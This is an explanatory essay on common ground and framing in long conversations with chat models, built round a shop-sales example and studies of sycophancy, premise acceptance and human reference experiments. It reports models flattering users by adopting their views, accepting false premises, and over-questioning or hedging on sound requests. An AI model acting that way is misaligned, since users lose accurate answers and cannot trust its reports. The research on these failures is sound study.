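# Common ground in long AI conversations and why models stop revising shared assumptions

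## Common ground, frames and how a chat model reads a conversation

Common ground is what the participants in a conversation take each other to accept for the purposes of that conversation. Speakers add to it as they talk and seldom revisit it. The idea comes from philosophy and linguistics, where it describes conversations between people. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude may do something similar in conversations that run to dozens or hundreds of messages. The hypothesis is that the longer a conversation has relied on one account of a problem, the less the model responds to contrary evidence. The findings on this are mixed.

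The owner of a small online shop asks a model for help, saying that sales have been falling and the prices are probably too high. The model agrees, so by turn 2 (counting each message from either side as one turn) they have agreed that falling sales are a pricing problem. They then compare competitors' prices, work out margins and draft a discount scheme. At turn 25 the owner mentions that the checkout page fails for half of all visitors. The model might reopen the diagnosis, or it might recommend fixing the page and carry on with the discounts.

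### Common ground and accommodation

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave a standard definition in *Common Ground* (2002). A proposition is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting is weaker than believing. For Stalnaker, to accept something is to treat it as true for some reason and to ignore, for the time being, the possibility that it is false. People usually accept something because they believe it, but a court presumes innocence for the sake of fairness, and a debater may grant a point to see where it leads.

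So a false assumption can be part of the common ground even when a conversation is working normally. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob at a cocktail party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he also knows whom she means and the drink doesn't matter to her point, so he doesn't correct her. In the shop, the owner wants help with the doubtful assumption itself, so leaving it uncorrected does much more harm.

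Taken literally, the definition requires an endless stack of beliefs about beliefs. Even a short stack looks implausible, because the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, counts 30 separate propositions for two people and only four levels. He finds more promise in an idea from a 1969 book by the philosopher David Lewis, that common ground rests on a shared basis. A basis is a fact or event that both people have access to, that shows each of them the other has access to it too, and that indicates the proposition in question. When two people agree aloud to meet at noon, their agreement is a basis. In a chat with a model, the transcript is the obvious candidate.

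An assertion is a proposal to add something to the common ground. In the simplest account, the common ground is a set of possible worlds, the situations that the speakers still treat as open, and an accepted assertion rules out some of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty and Barney agree that the day will stay dry but have not settled whether it will be warm enough to swim. Betty then reports a forecast of 24°C, which rules out the worlds with a cold afternoon. If C is the set of open worlds and p is the set of worlds where the assertion is true, the new common ground is C ∩ p. The shop owner and the model start with worlds in which sales fall because of high prices, dull stock, low traffic or a broken website, and after turn 2 only the worlds where high prices are the cause remain.

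Intersection can only remove worlds. To bring back a discarded cause, a speaker has to do something else, such as challenge or retract an earlier claim, and the news at turn 25 does not require that. The news removes much of the reason for blaming price, but it is consistent with everything the two have said, because a shop can have both a broken checkout and prices that drive customers away.

Much of the common ground is never asserted. A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. For example, "I have to pick up my sister at the airport" presupposes that the speaker has a sister. A listener who had never heard of the sister normally just adds her to the common ground and carries on. David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called this accommodation. His rule is roughly that if someone says something that requires a missing presupposition,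 the presupposition is added at once, within limits and as long as nobody objects. The conversational score, which includes what is presupposed, tends to change so that what was said counts as correct. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules and the count stays at three.

Accommodation works best for things that seem too ordinary to remark on. Stalnaker borrows a case from the linguist Kai von Fintel, in which a daughter tells her father that she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle. The father can work out that she is engaged, but he would want to talk about that news, and it is odd to present it as background. Someone who asks "How many more orders would a ten percent discount bring in?" takes for granted that people who want to order can do so, and hardly anyone would query that.

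### Grounding

Real speakers, unlike those in these models, mumble, mishear and change their minds halfway through a sentence, so they have to work to establish that a remark has been understood. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls this work grounding, a word that also has an unrelated use in AI, for tying a model's answers to sources. A contribution has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In a recorded exchange that the paper discusses, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats "have a car?", he confirms, and she then answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until her answer showed that she had understood it.

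Speaker and listener both need to believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, so they need more evidence of understanding when sharing a phone number than when gossiping. Clark and Brennan describe three common kinds of evidence: acknowledgments such as "uh huh", a fitting next turn, and continued attention, such as a steady gaze. A typed chat has no gaze and few acknowledgments, so the evidence is mostly the next turn, and a chat model nearly always produces one that looks fitting.

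Clark and Brennan use "accept" differently from Stalnaker. For them, accepting an utterance means showing that one has understood it, while for Stalnaker, accepting a proposition means treating it as true. A person can do the first without the second. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof, and Barney replies that he has never seen squirrels in the neighbourhood. Barney understands the claim and accepts that Fred is committed to it, but does not commit to it himself. A remark becomes common ground in the full sense only if both people understand it and treat it as true. People often do not say whether they treat a remark as true, and the other person assumes that they do.

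### The frame in the shop example

A frame is the set of shared assumptions that determine what the participants in a conversation treat as the problem and which answers they count as relevant. Four of these assumptions matter in the shop conversation.

| Assumption | How it came in | What turn 25 does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales are falling | The owner asserts it at turn 1 and the model does not question it | Nothing |
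| High prices are the cause | The owner suggests it and the model agrees at turn 2 | Removes much of the reason for believing it |
| People who want to buy can do so | Nobody states it; it enters by accommodation once the talk turns to discounts | Contradicts it |
| The task is to find better prices | It follows from the diagnosis, and later questions rely on it | Puts it in doubt |

The new fact directly contradicts only one assumption, that the checkout worked, and nobody had stated it. To reach the diagnosis, someone has to notice that the price analysis depended on that assumption.

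The last row works differently from the others. In *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the philosophers Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) draw on the linguist Craige Roberts's idea that conversations are organized around questions under discussion, which determine what counts as a relevant contribution. If two people are deciding where to eat and one says that her knee hurts, the other takes this as a request for somewhere nearby. Similarly, if the question at turn 25 is how to price the goods, the model can easily take a remark about the checkout as a remark about pricing, perhaps as a reason to wait before measuring the effect of the discount. Within that frame, the model considers the evidence only as it bears on pricing.

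Lewis's account suggests that reopening a shared assumption should be easy. He describes an official in trouble who says that he must either destroy the evidence or claim that he acted to stop Communism. A critic answers that he could also put the public interest first for once. The two must now consider a possibility they had been ignoring, and it remains under consideration. Lewis thought that the range of possibilities expands more easily than it contracts, though he could not say why. But the critic names the missing option, whereas the shop owner only reports a fault without saying that it might explain the sales, so the remark doesn't require anyone to widen the list of causes. Lewis also observes that when people plan together, they mostly make the plan more complete and only sometimes reopen a part that had been definite.

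Wording can help to hold a frame in place, since speakers tend to converge on each other's terms (entrainment) and to agree temporarily on what to call things (conceptual pacts). But a model can be right to keep a frame. If the checkout has always failed for half of all visitors, the price diagnosis could still be correct, but if it broke in the month when sales began to drop, price may have had little to do with the drop. It would be sensible for the model to ask when the failures began. Framing lock-in is a fall in a model's readiness to revise a frame, where the evidence in the conversation does not justify that fall.

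### What the model works from

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a reply by predicting one token after another. For each new reply, as Sterken and Kirkpatrick explain, the model takes as input the latest message and the earlier messages from both sides, up to a limit. This input is the context, and the limit is the size of the context window. Unlike a person, the model does not carry a running memory of the conversation from one reply to the next. When the shop model writes turn 26, its context contains the previous 25 messages. Twelve of them are its own replies, most of which treat price as the cause.

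When a conversation outgrows the window, the system drops the oldest text or replaces it with a shorter account (context summarization). Some systems also store details elsewhere and fetch them when they seem relevant. Twenty-five short messages fit easily into any current model's window, so for the shop this would matter only if the conversation went on much longer or included long documents. Sterken and Kirkpatrick warn that a summary can lose nuance and may emphasize different things than the user would. For example, a summary could turn the owner's "the prices are probably too high" into "the owner has a pricing problem", which leaves out the owner's uncertainty.

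Training shapes what a model does with all this text. The model first learns to predict text. Instruction training then shows it examples of requests with good responses, so that it answers a question where it might otherwise have continued the text. In preference training, people or other models rate its replies, and the training makes the kinds they favour more likely. This improves helpfulness but can also reward agreeing with the user.

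Sterken and Kirkpatrick think this setup falls short of human conversation, in which people build up context jointly and adjust it as they go. A user instead has to describe the situation to a model in a prompt. They argue that models then treat the prompt as a fixed frame and interpret later turns strictly inside it, even when the user's goals have changed. This is close to the lock-in hypothesis, but they support it with invented cases, such as a user who starts on climate policy and turns to historical precedents, and report no measurements. Some of their other examples are out of date. They write that a user cannot get a model to adopt a sarcastic tone without a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats its safety training), but current chat models will do so on request.

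The same paper describes the opposite failure, in which a model loses the early part of a conversation and may then contradict what it said there or recommend a second fix that conflicts with the first. A model that keeps everything, however, may mix up separate matters and answer a billing question with advice about a software bug. Sterken and Kirkpatrick treat this as a dilemma between remembering too much and too little. They propose a standard for conversational systems called CONTEXT-ALIGN. Its eleven requirements include keeping track of how each contribution changes the shared assumptions, pointing out when the shared context has broken down, and letting users ask what the model currently takes the context to be.

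A transcript is poorly suited to that kind of tracking because it records what each side said but can leave its status unclear. "Yes, let's treat it as pricing" might express a firm conclusion, a working assumption or mere politeness. Lewis imagines two people planning to steal plutonium. They may intend to steal it or may only want to show that the plant needs better security, and many of their sentences would be the same in either case. Sometimes the words do mark the difference ("just for the sake of argument"), but then the model has to recognize the marker, possibly twenty messages later, and apply it to everything that depended on the assumption.

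Researchers on dialogue systems have tried to store this information separately. *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, a set of summer school lecture slides (Jokinen and Traum, 2026), lists degrees of groundedness, from material that nobody has introduced yet, through material that got no response and material that the listener acknowledged or repeated back, to material that both sides already knew. Jokinen and Traum also describe a graph of the dialogue that labels each item with its status. The system treats an implicitly grounded item as settled unless contrary evidence appears. An ordinary chat transcript has no such labels. If the owner had written at turn 15 that price was perhaps not the cause after all, the agreement at turn 2 would still be in the text word for word, and the model would have to work out again at every later reply which of the two messages still held.

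## What counts as framing lock-in, and when holding on is justified

Suppose the shop model keeps recommending discounts after the owner mentions the broken checkout. The model may still have good reason to think that prices matter, so this reply alone doesn't show that anything went wrong. We can compare it with a second conversation, in which the owner sends a single message that gives all the same facts, says once that the prices are probably too high, and then reports that the checkout fails for half of all visitors. If the model drops the pricing diagnosis more readily here than it did at turn 25, framing lock-in is the part of that difference that the facts don't explain.

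In a hypothetical example, the model might drop the diagnosis in 80 of 100 runs of the short version and 50 of 100 runs of the long one. Perhaps the long conversation included the finding that rival shops charge a fifth less, and the short message left it out. When the owner adds that finding to the short version, the model drops the diagnosis in only 65 of 100 runs. The finding therefore accounts for half of the 30-run gap, and lock-in accounts for the other half.

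The short message has to include the owner's suspicion about prices, because wording affects models even within a single message. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark with questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics, tested nine open models. Models that did well on each version of a question could still answer differently when only the phrasing changed. If only the long conversation mentioned the suspicion, the comparison would mix this effect with lock-in. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, define sycophancy by a similar comparison. They keep the content of a prompt fixed, reverse the opinion that the user hints at, and measure how much the answer shifts with it.

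The closest experiment covers only one earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told it what a second, fictitious model had answered and how accurate that model was, and asked for a final answer. The final prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". When the advice contradicted the first answer, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases if the first answer was hidden and in 39.2% if it was visible. The effect vanished when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, so Gemma seems to have favoured the answer because it was its own.

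The experiment also shows why the comparison needs a standard, such as an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which changes its confidence exactly as far as the evidence warrants. With its first answer hidden, Gemma moved about 2.6 times as far as the opposing advice justified, and its confidence in that answer ended 0.30 too low on a 0-to-1 scale. With the answer visible, its confidence ended 0.09 too high, which was closer to the right level even though Gemma resisted the advice more. The extra resistance was unjustified, because seeing its own answer gave Gemma no new evidence, but it counteracted Gemma's overreaction to the advice.

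### Repetition and evidence

A model can be justified in holding on to an assumption that later turns out to be wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available at the time. A model can follow good evidence to a wrong answer, or accept an unsupported claim that happens to be true.

A long conversation may contain a lot of support for a claim or may only repeat it. The arithmetic below shows why confusing the two is a mistake, though it does not describe how models compute. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose the odds start even and the first statement of the claim is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The conversation states the claim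 ten times in all, and then evidence arrives that favours the opposite by 20 to 1.

| | Each statement wrongly counted as new evidence | Claim counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| After ten statements | 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| After the contrary evidence | About 2.9 to 1 in favour | 0.075 to 1 |
| Probability that the claim is true | About 74% | About 7% |

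Eight statements are enough to outweigh the contrary evidence, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. But if ten customers had complained about the prices independently, multiplying ten times would be correct, and the owner would be right to keep suspecting the prices. In the shop conversation, the owner's first remark provides some evidence, though weak, because owners know something about their shops. The model's agreement adds no further evidence, and neither does a discount scheme that assumes the diagnosis is correct.

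Shapira and colleagues likewise use Bayes' rule only as a standard, and they note that models often depart from it. Nobody knows the exact likelihood ratio of a remark in a chat. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) adds that a single case can seldom show whether someone held on for good reasons. It looks across many cases for belief entrenchment, in which a model's starting opinion predicts which way its opinion will move, as an ideal reasoner's would not. The paper reports entrenchment in forecasting, debates about values and reviews of research papers. A model can be entrenched without being locked in, because if it is equally entrenched after one message and after fifty, the conversation did not cause the entrenchment.

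### Sycophancy, tone, forgetting and persona

Sycophancy and lock-in can occur in the same conversation, even though they seem like opposites because a sycophantic model gives way too easily. The shop owner says that a 20 percent discount seems steep, and the model agrees that 10 percent would be wiser. The owner has second thoughts, and the model switches back to supporting 20 percent. It has reversed itself twice without questioning whether price is the problem. Each reversal is also another frame-bearing turn, meaning a message from either side that states the frame or relies on it.

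Models often accept a user's frame from the start. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots that could search for news on questions with false premises. The chatbots tended to take the user's account of events as true and then look for material that fitted it. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at spotting false premises, accepted 20% of them, and GPT-5 accepted 64%. Companies have since replaced both models. These results are about the first reply, so they don't show lock-in, which is when a frame becomes harder to give up later.

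Making a model less sycophantic does not necessarily improve its revisability, which is how reliably it gives up an assumption when good contrary evidence arrives and keeps it when the evidence is poor. Shapira and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, such as a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions were correct. In two small open models, the researchers also switched off 1,000 weights (numbers set in training) chosen using only examples of sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources.

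Training can have the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish giving up a correct answer under pressure alone from correcting a wrong one in response to evidence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to resist pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, the trained model gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, which a test that only applied pressure would have counted as a success. But it also corrected itself 53.7 points less often when shown a relevant reference note.

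Tone is a poor guide to whether a model has revised anything. The shop model might call the news about the checkout "a great catch" and go straight back to discussing discounts. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) separate the manner of a reply from its substance. Being receptive means engaging thoughtfully with a view, whether or not one shares it. If a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge poor, a sycophantic model would call the poem excellent. A receptive model can instead say that it sees the appeal but finds important flaws, which the researchers call receptive independence.

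Common tests of social sycophancy count signs such as validation and positivity, which are also signs of receptiveness. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite replies to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong, making the replies more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored as more sycophantic. To measure deference itself, the researchers described each conflict once from the user's side and once in the third person, and checked whether the verdict changed. Three leading models showed almost no deference. Two of them began to favour users slightly when told to be more receptive. When they gave a verdict first and then reworded it, they became more receptive with almost no added deference. For the same reason, a test of lock-in should look at the model's diagnosis and ignore how warmly it responds to the evidence.

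Forgetting earlier turns usually works against lock-in, since a model that loses track of a frame is unlikely to keep applying it. *StateWise* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B followed 88.7% of a user's current constraints at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, found that models tended to lose track of constraints that had not stood out in the conversation. But a model can also forget a correction, and this looks just like lock-in. In the *StateWise* tests, the model went back to a withdrawn constraint in 11% of the turns after the user changed it. To tell the two apart, the shop owner could ask the model what it has been told about the checkout. If it describes the fault accurately and still treats price as the cause, it has not forgotten the correction.

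A persona is the character a model presents, such as a cautious adviser or an eager business partner. If the shop model has drifted from one to the other by turn 25, its answers on other matters, such as whether to sign a new lease, should have changed too. Lock-in, by contrast, affects only one frame and what depends on it.

### Assumptions that are meant to hold

Sometimes the participants intend an assumption to stay in place, and any short version of the conversation must record that. The simplest case is a premise someone stipulates for the sake of argument. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to school mathematics problems. One problem about Jones gave no prices. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, a model replied that it could not tell because the problem contained no financial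 information. When the question instead added that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied by 14 and answered $42. Four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters replied that a question was unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could use the added premise in a calculation.

Madiraju grants that $42 is a legitimate answer to a conditional question, since nobody had told the models to reject premises. Learning that Jones really charges $5 would not change what follows from assuming he charges $3. Lock-in would begin if the model later used $3 as the real price. In similar tests with reading passages, models sometimes wrote that the passage contained the invented premise, which already treats a supposition as a fact.

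If a user and a model are writing a story set on a moon with breathable air, real astronomy is no reason to revise what they have agreed. An earlier chapter can be a reason, for example if the captain dies in it and the model now has him giving orders. When the user steps out of the story to ask about the real moon, the model should drop the story's assumptions.

A settled decision in a project is harder to judge because changing it takes work. Suppose a team chose a database with a model's help and has built on it for thirty turns when a test shows that a rival product is 20 percent faster. The model can accept the result and still advise the team to stay, if moving would take three weeks and the extra speed would save less time than that. The time needed to move is a good reason to stay, but the work already done is not. The model would show lock-in if it played down the test result, or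 if it advised staying here but advised moving in a fresh conversation with the same trade-offs.

Finally, the user may be the only one who holds the frame. Suppose the shop model said at turn 2 that it doubted the pricing diagnosis, and the owner asked for a discount scheme anyway. The diagnosis is not common ground, and the model has no view to revise when it drafts the scheme. If after twenty turns of drafting it presents the diagnosis as its own view, without new evidence, it has mistaken helping with the scheme for agreeing with the diagnosis. To avoid this, it has to keep track of what the user believes and it does not. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an evaluation in which even advanced models often failed to acknowledge that a person can hold a false belief.

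### The complaint that models reopen premises too much

Some users complain of the opposite problem, that models question shared assumptions too much. Larson, in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, distinguishes between asking whether to accept a claim and assuming it to see what follows. When a physician says that a biopsy has confirmed a skin cancer, people discuss treatment and don't ask whether there was a biopsy unless something casts doubt on it. Larson finds that models often keep questioning such claims, and blames training that rewards caution.

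In *Ideologies Embed Taboos Against Common Knowledge Formation*, Hoffman describes a chat in which ChatGPT didn't hold on to a conclusion it had reached. He took it through official US data on how long poultry must stay at a given temperature for the bacteria to die. ChatGPT eventually concluded that 145°F could be safe, but it drifted back towards the usual advice of 160 to 165°F with each new turn. If Hoffman is right, a model may hold too firmly to assumptions from its training and too loosely to what a conversation has established. Both writers rely on their own chats and offer no measurements, and Claude wrote much of Hoffman's account.

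Tests on single requests suggest that models accept faulty premises more often than they wrongly criticize sound ones. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models pairs of requests for recommendations, one sound and one with a faulty premise. The models wrongly criticized 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%) and missed about half of the faulty premises. *CausalT5k* (2026), a benchmark on cause and effect, found a problem closer to Larson's complaint. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 hedged too much on 15% of questions about what would have happened under different conditions, often withholding an answer that the case fully determined.

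Models challenge far more sound premises when someone tells them to look for faults. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, asked a model to check the premises of real questions, and it wrongly challenged 57% of the sound ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that the methods that caught the most false presuppositions also tended to reject the most true ones. In a sample of 100 real chatbot questions, the researchers found a false presupposition in only about 13. At that rate, simply answering the question gave the best results overall. Making models question everything to prevent lock-in would therefore probably do more harm than good in ordinary use.

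Phrasing may explain part of the disagreement between users and tests. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on 25 falsehoods, varying how each was worded but keeping the question and the chance to correct the error the same. The model went along with 18 of them when the wording presupposed the falsehood, but with only 3 when the prompt offered it as a premise and 1 when a leading question suggested it. So a model may be more likely to challenge an assumption that a user states outright than one built into a question, as when the shop owner asks how many more orders a discount would bring.

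### The hypothesis as four premises

The hypothesis about long conversations rests on three premises and draws the fourth from them.

| Premise | Strongest objection |
|---|---|
| Conversations accumulate shared assumptions | A longer transcript contains more text, but a model can write replies that fit an assumption without having established it with the user |
| Speakers treat these assumptions as settled | People do reopen them when a mistake would cost enough, and otherwise it is often sensible to leave them alone |
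| Models reproduce that treatment | People may avoid reopening a point to save effort or embarrassment, and a model that takes in the whole transcript for each reply may have neither reason |
| So contrary evidence moves models less as frame-bearing turns accumulate | Models often react too strongly to new information, and long conversations can change their views |

The fourth premise could be true even if the others are false, for example because models tend to continue whatever pattern a text has set. Some evidence already counts against this premise. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which persuasion over many turns changed models' positions on a range of topics. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked what models believed as they searched for the best candidate in biochemical problems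 and received new data at each step. The models overreacted to the data, and most of their initial belief seemed to disappear at the first step. The paper concludes that this pattern rules out entrenchment. But those initial beliefs came from background information about the task and had not been reinforced by a user agreeing with them over many turns.

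## Why people seldom reopen what they have agreed

Most of the evidence that people treat shared assumptions as settled comes from experiments on how they name objects. Names are easy to study because a researcher can record every word, see when a pair changes a description, and check whether both people meant the same object. It is much harder to tell when two people have stopped believing a shared assumption such as that high prices explain a fall in sales.

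### How partners settle on a description

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated students in pairs with a screen between them. Each student had a copy of the same 12 cards, which showed abstract figures from the Chinese tangram puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put their own cards in that order. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time.

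One director first described a figure as looking like "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round this had become "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about 1. The pairs misplaced only 2% of the cards.

The pairs also checked less as they went on. In the first round, matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements, and on 37% they asked the director to confirm a detail they had added themselves. By the sixth round these figures were 3% and 2%. Matchers offered a different description on 10% of placements in the first round and on none in the last. The pairs made so few errors that they had little need to check, but a pair that checks less also has fewer chances to catch a mistake.

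Pairs did sometimes revisit a description they had accepted. One director described a figure as a person standing on one leg with a tail, and the matcher said okay. The director then added that it looked like an ice skater and used that name in every later round.

Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, had pairs of players in separate rooms move through a computer maze of boxes joined by paths. Each player could see only their own position and sometimes needed the other to step on a particular box to open the gates, so they had to keep describing where they were. Over 56 games, players gave 1,396 descriptions of four main kinds. They traced a path ("go two along and two up"), gave a grid reference such as C4, named a line of boxes and a place on it, or picked out a shape such as a rectangle and a corner of it.

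Partners converged on the same kind of description (entrainment). Garrod and Anderson could compare two games for 20 of the pairs. Both partners mainly used the same kind of description in 10 of these pairs in the first game and in 19 in the second. By chance, fewer than a third of pairs would have matched.

The players often converged on a different description from the one they had started with. Of the 36 who had a clear favourite in both games, half changed it between games. Eight of the nine who had first favoured lines still did, but only one of the nine who had first favoured shapes kept that preference. Some pairs had moved from a small maze to a larger one, which may explain some of the switching. Even so, these players became more alike while giving up many of their early choices, so pairs can converge without keeping what they first agreed.

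An agreed description can also outlast the need for it. In *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) had pairs match pictures of everyday objects. When a set contained several shoes, people used a specific name such as "penny loafer" to pick one out. In a later set with only one shoe, they often kept the longer name even though "shoe" would have been enough, especially if they had used the longer name many times. They were less likely to keep it with a new partner. Brennan and Clark concluded that the partners had made a conceptual pact, which covers how to see the object as well as what to call it.

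This is fairly weak evidence that agreements resist change, because speakers often give more detail than a listener needs, as Ibarra and Tanenhaus point out in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts* (2016). Saying "penny loafer" where "shoe" would do only adds a word and doesn't mislead the listener.

Keeping to an agreed description usually saves effort. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had 32 pairs of people match pictures of baskets by typed chat. Over four rounds, the pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to more than 90%, and they used about 75 fewer words in each round than in the one before. One pair agreed to call a basket "scary rodent" and then needed few other words to identify it. If they had reconsidered the name every time, they would have lost most of that saving in words.

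### Effort, agreement or priming

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attribute these results to what they call least collaborative effort. Two speakers try to keep their combined work low, so a director may offer a rough description and leave the matcher to improve it. Once a description works, replacing it would take both of them more turns. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an earlier finding that fits this account: people shorten their repeated descriptions less when they talk to a tape recorder, with no listener to show understanding.

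Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that listeners may also let a doubtful description pass because rejecting it could offend the speaker, who evidently thought it good enough, and could expose their own ignorance. Listeners therefore put up with some uncertainty and sometimes pretend to understand, trusting that the meaning will become clear later or won't matter.

Conceptual pacts add a commitment to a particular partner. If two people have agreed to call something "the shiny cylinder", each can expect the other, but not a stranger, to keep calling it that.

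Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod (2004), in *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue*, put more weight on priming, in which hearing a word or sentence structure makes it easier to use. In their theory of interactive alignment, speakers copy each other largely automatically. Sharing words helps them share meanings and eventually form a similar picture of the situation, so they seldom have to work out what the other person knows.

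Even with automatic alignment, two people can understand a situation differently for a while. *The Challenge of Dialogue*, the opening chapter of a later book by Pickering and Garrod, describes two players of the maze game who exchange several remarks while misunderstanding where one of them is. Then one player, worried, asks a question that reveals the problem, and a few remarks later they agree on the position and how to describe it.

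Another possibility is that shared ground is mostly a by-product of memory. Horton and Gerrig, in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, argue that it doesn't require a special record of what each partner knows. Seeing a colleague can remind you of a name the two of you used last week.

These explanations overlap, but they suggest different reasons for giving up an agreed description.

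| Explanation | Why people keep a description | When they should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Least collaborative effort | Replacing it takes extra turns | When keeping it would cause more trouble than replacing it |
| Conceptual pacts | Each partner expects the other to keep it | When the partner or the purpose changes |
| Interactive alignment | Recent use has made it easier to say and understand | When other words become easier, whoever has used them |
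| Ordinary memory | The partner and the setting bring it to mind | When those reminders change |

In *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), Metzing and Brennan tested whether it matters which partner uses a name. Participants first agreed on names for objects with a speaker who was working for the researchers. Then either that speaker or a newcomer referred to the same objects by the old name or a new one, such as "the silver pipe" for "the shiny cylinder". Participants found the object equally quickly whichever speaker used the old name. But they were slower to look at the object when the original speaker switched to a new name than when a newcomer used that name.

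Simple priming does not predict that difference, since participants had heard the old name equally often in both cases. They seem to have expected the original speaker to keep to the agreement, and perhaps wondered whether the new name meant a different object. Memory could also explain the result if the speaker's voice reminded them of the old name.

Later experiments gave conflicting results about how much the partner matters. Kronmüller and Barr (2015) combined the eye-tracking studies in a meta-analysis and found both a general advantage for established names and effects of who was speaking. These effects appeared at different times after a listener heard the name, which suggests that more than one process is involved. In all these experiments, though, breaking an agreement slowed the listener only briefly. A delay in finding the silver pipe shows that the listener didn't expect the new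 name, but it doesn't show that the listener refused to accept it.

### When people drop an agreed description

Ibarra and Tanenhaus gave people a better reason to change the names they had agreed on. In their first experiment, nine pairs built toy animals from oddly shaped pieces. They first picked the pieces out of a bin without knowing what they would build, and one pair called a piece "the wrench". When that pair started to assemble a lion, they called the same piece "the leg" without discussing the change. Across the experiment, people changed established names more often once they began building.

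Sometimes the supposed leg did not fit. In all 16 cases like this, the pair went back to the earlier name. They had remembered the old agreement but had not felt bound by it while building the animal.

The second experiment changed what was on the board but not the task. Fifteen pairs slid picture tiles around a grid, with some pictures covered at first. A pair might have been calling an abstract figure "the camel" when a move uncovered a more realistic camel. People added a distinguishing word or phrase in 19.6% of their references to these pictures before a competing picture appeared, and in 53.2% afterwards.

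How often a pair had already used the name made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that repetition alone entrenches an agreement, although fifteen pairs might be too few to reveal a small effect. It also seems to conflict with Brennan and Clark's finding that frequently used names were more likely to persist.

The two results may differ because the old name failed in only one of them. With two camels on the board, "the camel" no longer identifies a single picture, so the speaker has to change the description. "Penny loafer" still identifies the picture when there is only one shoe. The earlier shop conversation is more like the second case. News of the broken checkout does not make "pricing problem" ambiguous, so the owner and the model can keep using it without confusion.

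A computer simulation also suggests that people should revise an interpretation when what they hear is ambiguous, but it is weaker evidence. Liu, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Surprise*, modelled a listener trying to work out which photo a speaker had in mind. They represented the listener's current interpretation as probabilities spread over 49 regions of the photo. Each new message points to some regions more than others, and the listener combines it with the old interpretation:

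new interpretation = (1 − ρ) × old interpretation + ρ × what the latest message suggests

The number ρ lies between 0 and 1, and at 0.1 the listener keeps 90% of the old interpretation. Liu and colleagues compared several rules for choosing ρ. With a rule that raised ρ whenever a message clashed with the current interpretation, the system placed the right photo among its top ten guesses 8.6% of the time. With ρ fixed at 0.1, it did so about 42% of the time. A more flexible rule, which learned to weigh five signals, did about as well as the fixed one. It revised less when a message clashed with the old interpretation and more when the message was ambiguous.

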